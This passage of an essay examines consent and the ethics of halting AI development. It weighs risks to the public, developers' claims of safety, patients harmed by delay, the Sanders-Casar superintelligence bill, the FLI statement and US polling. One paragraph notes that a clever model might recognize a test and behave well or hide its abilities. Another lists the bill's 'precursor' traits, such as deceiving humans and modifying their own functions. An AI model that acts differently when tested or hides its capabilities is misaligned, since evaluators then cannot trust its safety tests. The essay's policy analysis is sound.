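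The argument also applies to whoever enforces the halt. Cutting a laboratory's power supply endangers few people, but attacking a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, and people in a third country could fairly object that nobody had asked them. A pivotal act carried out by an AGI would be worse still. If the AGI carried anything like the chance of mass death that Yudkowsky was willing to accept, whoever used it would be imposing a risk on everyone without their consent, which is what they forbade the laboratories to do. They could reply, perhaps correctly, that the alternative was more dangerous, but this is an argument from consequences, and the laboratories can make it too. Aaronson's defense of a 2 percent risk has the same form.

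### A developer who denies the risk

A developer that believes its system is safe will reject step 2. It may compare the training run to crossing a street, which doesn't require the world's permission.

A developer's belief that its system is safe isn't enough on its own, just as a driver who feels certain of clearing a gap still needs the passengers to agree. Häggström thinks developers have to show convincingly, before they release a system, that the risk is small, and he doubts that their tests can do this. Testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a model will face. A clever model might recognize a test and behave well or hide its abilities. Testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe to use, which would be reckless if it were very good at manipulating people.

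But it isn't clear whom the developer has to convince. If it must convince everybody, any one person has a veto. If it has to convince only its own staff, it is judging its own case. The defender of a halt needs someone in between, such as a panel of scientists or a regulator, and the developer may never have agreed to let them judge. So the argument removes the need for the developer's consent to a halt, but the defender must still explain who may decide that a risk is serious.

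Uncertainty makes this less of a problem. Suppose the developer puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion, its critics put it at 5 percent, and an outsider thinks there is one chance in ten that the critics are right. The outsider then faces a risk of about 0.5 percent, or 40 million expected deaths, and can think the developer is probably right but still want it to stop. The developer would reach the same conclusion unless it gave its critics almost no chance of being right, which is hard to justify about a technology nobody fully understands.

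This reasoning shouldn't apply to every alarm. If one person claimed without evidence that a new library would end the world, even a one-in-a-million chance that they were right would mean 8,000 expected deaths. Critics have to support their estimate of a one-in-ten chance with evidence that others can examine.

### Patients who lose treatments through delay

Patients whom a future AI system might cure have not consented to a halt on AI development, and some of them would die waiting. They could reasonably ask why a laboratory needs permission to endanger people when whoever imposes the halt doesn't need permission to delay their treatment.

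Stopping a willing laboratory from developing a cure is similar to blocking the road when a doctor is bringing medicine to a dying man, which is more than a failure to help. So it is not enough to answer that a laboratory which kills people takes away something they have a right to, while a patient has no right to a treatment that does not exist yet.

But there may be a good reason to block it. If the doctor could arrive in time only by driving through a crowd, a police officer could stop the car without asking the patient. The patient has a claim to help, but not to help that puts thousands of others in serious danger. The asymmetry therefore holds when the danger is large, but if the only danger were a slightly worn tire, the officer should let the car through.

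Judged by average lives saved, a short halt looks worthwhile, but a long one needs a much stronger case. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is unrealistic, a one-year halt would lose 60 million lives. It would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to reduce it by more than 7.5 points. If AI would instead save one million people a year, the thresholds would be about 0.013 and 0.13 points.

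The losses also depend on what the halt covers. Rep. Greg Casar, one of the two sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If existing systems can find most of the treatments patients need, patients lose much less.

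By this point the argument depends mostly on how many people would die in each case. Consent still explains why the laboratory can't justify risking other people's lives simply by adding up the benefits. But it doesn't show that the actor may ignore the patients. An actor that took consent seriously would review the halt often and exempt safe medical work wherever it could.

### Three approaches and whose agreement they seek

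In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on September 23, 2026. A third approach relies on voluntary commitments, in which laboratories decide for themselves when they would stop.

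| Approach | Whose agreement it seeks | Whom it would bind without their agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Scientists and the public, before anyone lifts the prohibition | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | U.S. lawmakers, and foreign governments for a worldwide ban | Developers under U.S. law, including those who object |
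| Voluntary commitments | The laboratories | No laboratory, though everyone else would bear whatever risk the commitments allowed |

The statement calls for public support before a prohibition ends but not before one begins. The asymmetry argument, that people need permission to take the risk but not to forbid it, would explain this. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organizers also complain that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent."

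The statement doesn't specify how much public buy-in would be enough. If 90 percent of the world's people agreed to superintelligence, 800 million would not have. Perhaps its two conditions serve different purposes, with the scientific consensus ensuring that the risk is small enough that nobody needs a veto, and the public then deciding whether it wants the social changes. The statement had 71,390 signatures at the latest count, or about one for every 112,000 people alive. The signatures show that many people care about the issue, but the signers can't consent for anyone else.

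The bill relies on the authority Congress ordinarily claims. Developers would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work, and get its approval before releasing an advanced system to the public. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support does not commit their employers, and the DeepMind employee said he was not speaking for the company.

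Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also presented the bill as a way of holding companies to their word, noting that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their technology outran their ability to keep it safe. A promise is the standard way to take on an obligation, but a company that says it will stop when its safeguards fail has not agreed to let a federal department decide when they have failed. At most it owes the public a pause under the conditions it described, and only if it meant to make a promise rather than announce a policy it could later change.

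The same office said that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine the future of humanity, but Congress can act only for Americans. President Trump told the United Nations that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so he would presumably oppose giving people in other countries a vote. Roll Call reported that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. People in other countries could instead object that America would be deciding alone how much risk they should face.

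The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, according to the bill's sponsors, AI already in use has these traits. If so, the bill would apply to many developers who aren't trying to build superintelligence. The asymmetry argument supports the ban only for systems that put people at serious risk, and a system that can deceive someone in a test may not pose that risk.

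In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a "permanent, unilateral ban." The difference matters for consent, though less than it may seem, because a later Congress could repeal a permanent ban. Lawmakers would have to seek agreement again to extend a temporary pause, while a permanent ban would continue if they did nothing.

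Only voluntary commitments would bind a developer solely by its own agreement. Even Wolff could accept common limits if every laboratory agreed to them, but because those limits depend on agreement, they would not restrain a laboratory that refused. The laboratories would also be agreeing with each other about a risk that falls mostly on other people. In the taxi example, several drivers would be agreeing, without consulting their passengers, on how wide a gap they may jump. Casar objected to voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, saying that no other industry works this way.

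### What Americans told pollsters

The statement's phrase "public buy-in" closely matches wording in a poll that the Future of Life Institute published at about the same time. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 U.S. adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks." They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics feared extreme risks.

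The pollsters counted 64 percent of adults as "not bought in," meaning they thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that developers should first confirm they could control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent were "bought in," meaning they wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16 percent were ambiguous.

The 64 percent combines two different views. Only 30 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, so the result supports the statement's conditional prohibition better than a permanent ban. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's own summary, reports a separate question in which 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In the same survey, 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated"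 development. At least 37 percent must therefore have supported both, perhaps because they wanted a pause first and slow development afterward. A government couldn't tell from these answers which halt people had in mind.

Not all the answers were well informed. The survey tested what people knew about AI's existing abilities, and 24 percent scored high. Among these high scorers, 79 percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. Knowledge seems to go with greater caution here, though the high scorers were also older and better educated. Of the high scorers, 91 percent also thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI with the skills of human experts.

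The institute also cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37 percent of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. So people can want a pause without expecting extinction, and some may care more about jobs or the power of technology companies. Their support helps a halt politically, but if lawmakers justified a halt only by the risk of extinction, it might not be the one these people wanted.

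Even a very large majority would not amount to each person's consent. The 16 percent who were bought in represent more than 40 million American adults, and on Simmons's view the others can't agree to a halt on their behalf. If opinion reversed and 64 percent wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, they likewise couldn't agree to risk the lives of the rest. Bryson Gillette found that 46 percent of adults used AI tools at least weekly, but using AI is not consent to the risk, any more than taking a taxi is consent to jump a bridge in it.

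The poll is more useful as evidence of whom people would trust to decide. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents favored international scientific organizations and national regulators, and they also ranked independent scientific organizations ahead of the companies developing it. A laboratory that carried out a pivotal act could cite wide support for stopping AI, but the same respondents preferred to have someone else in charge.
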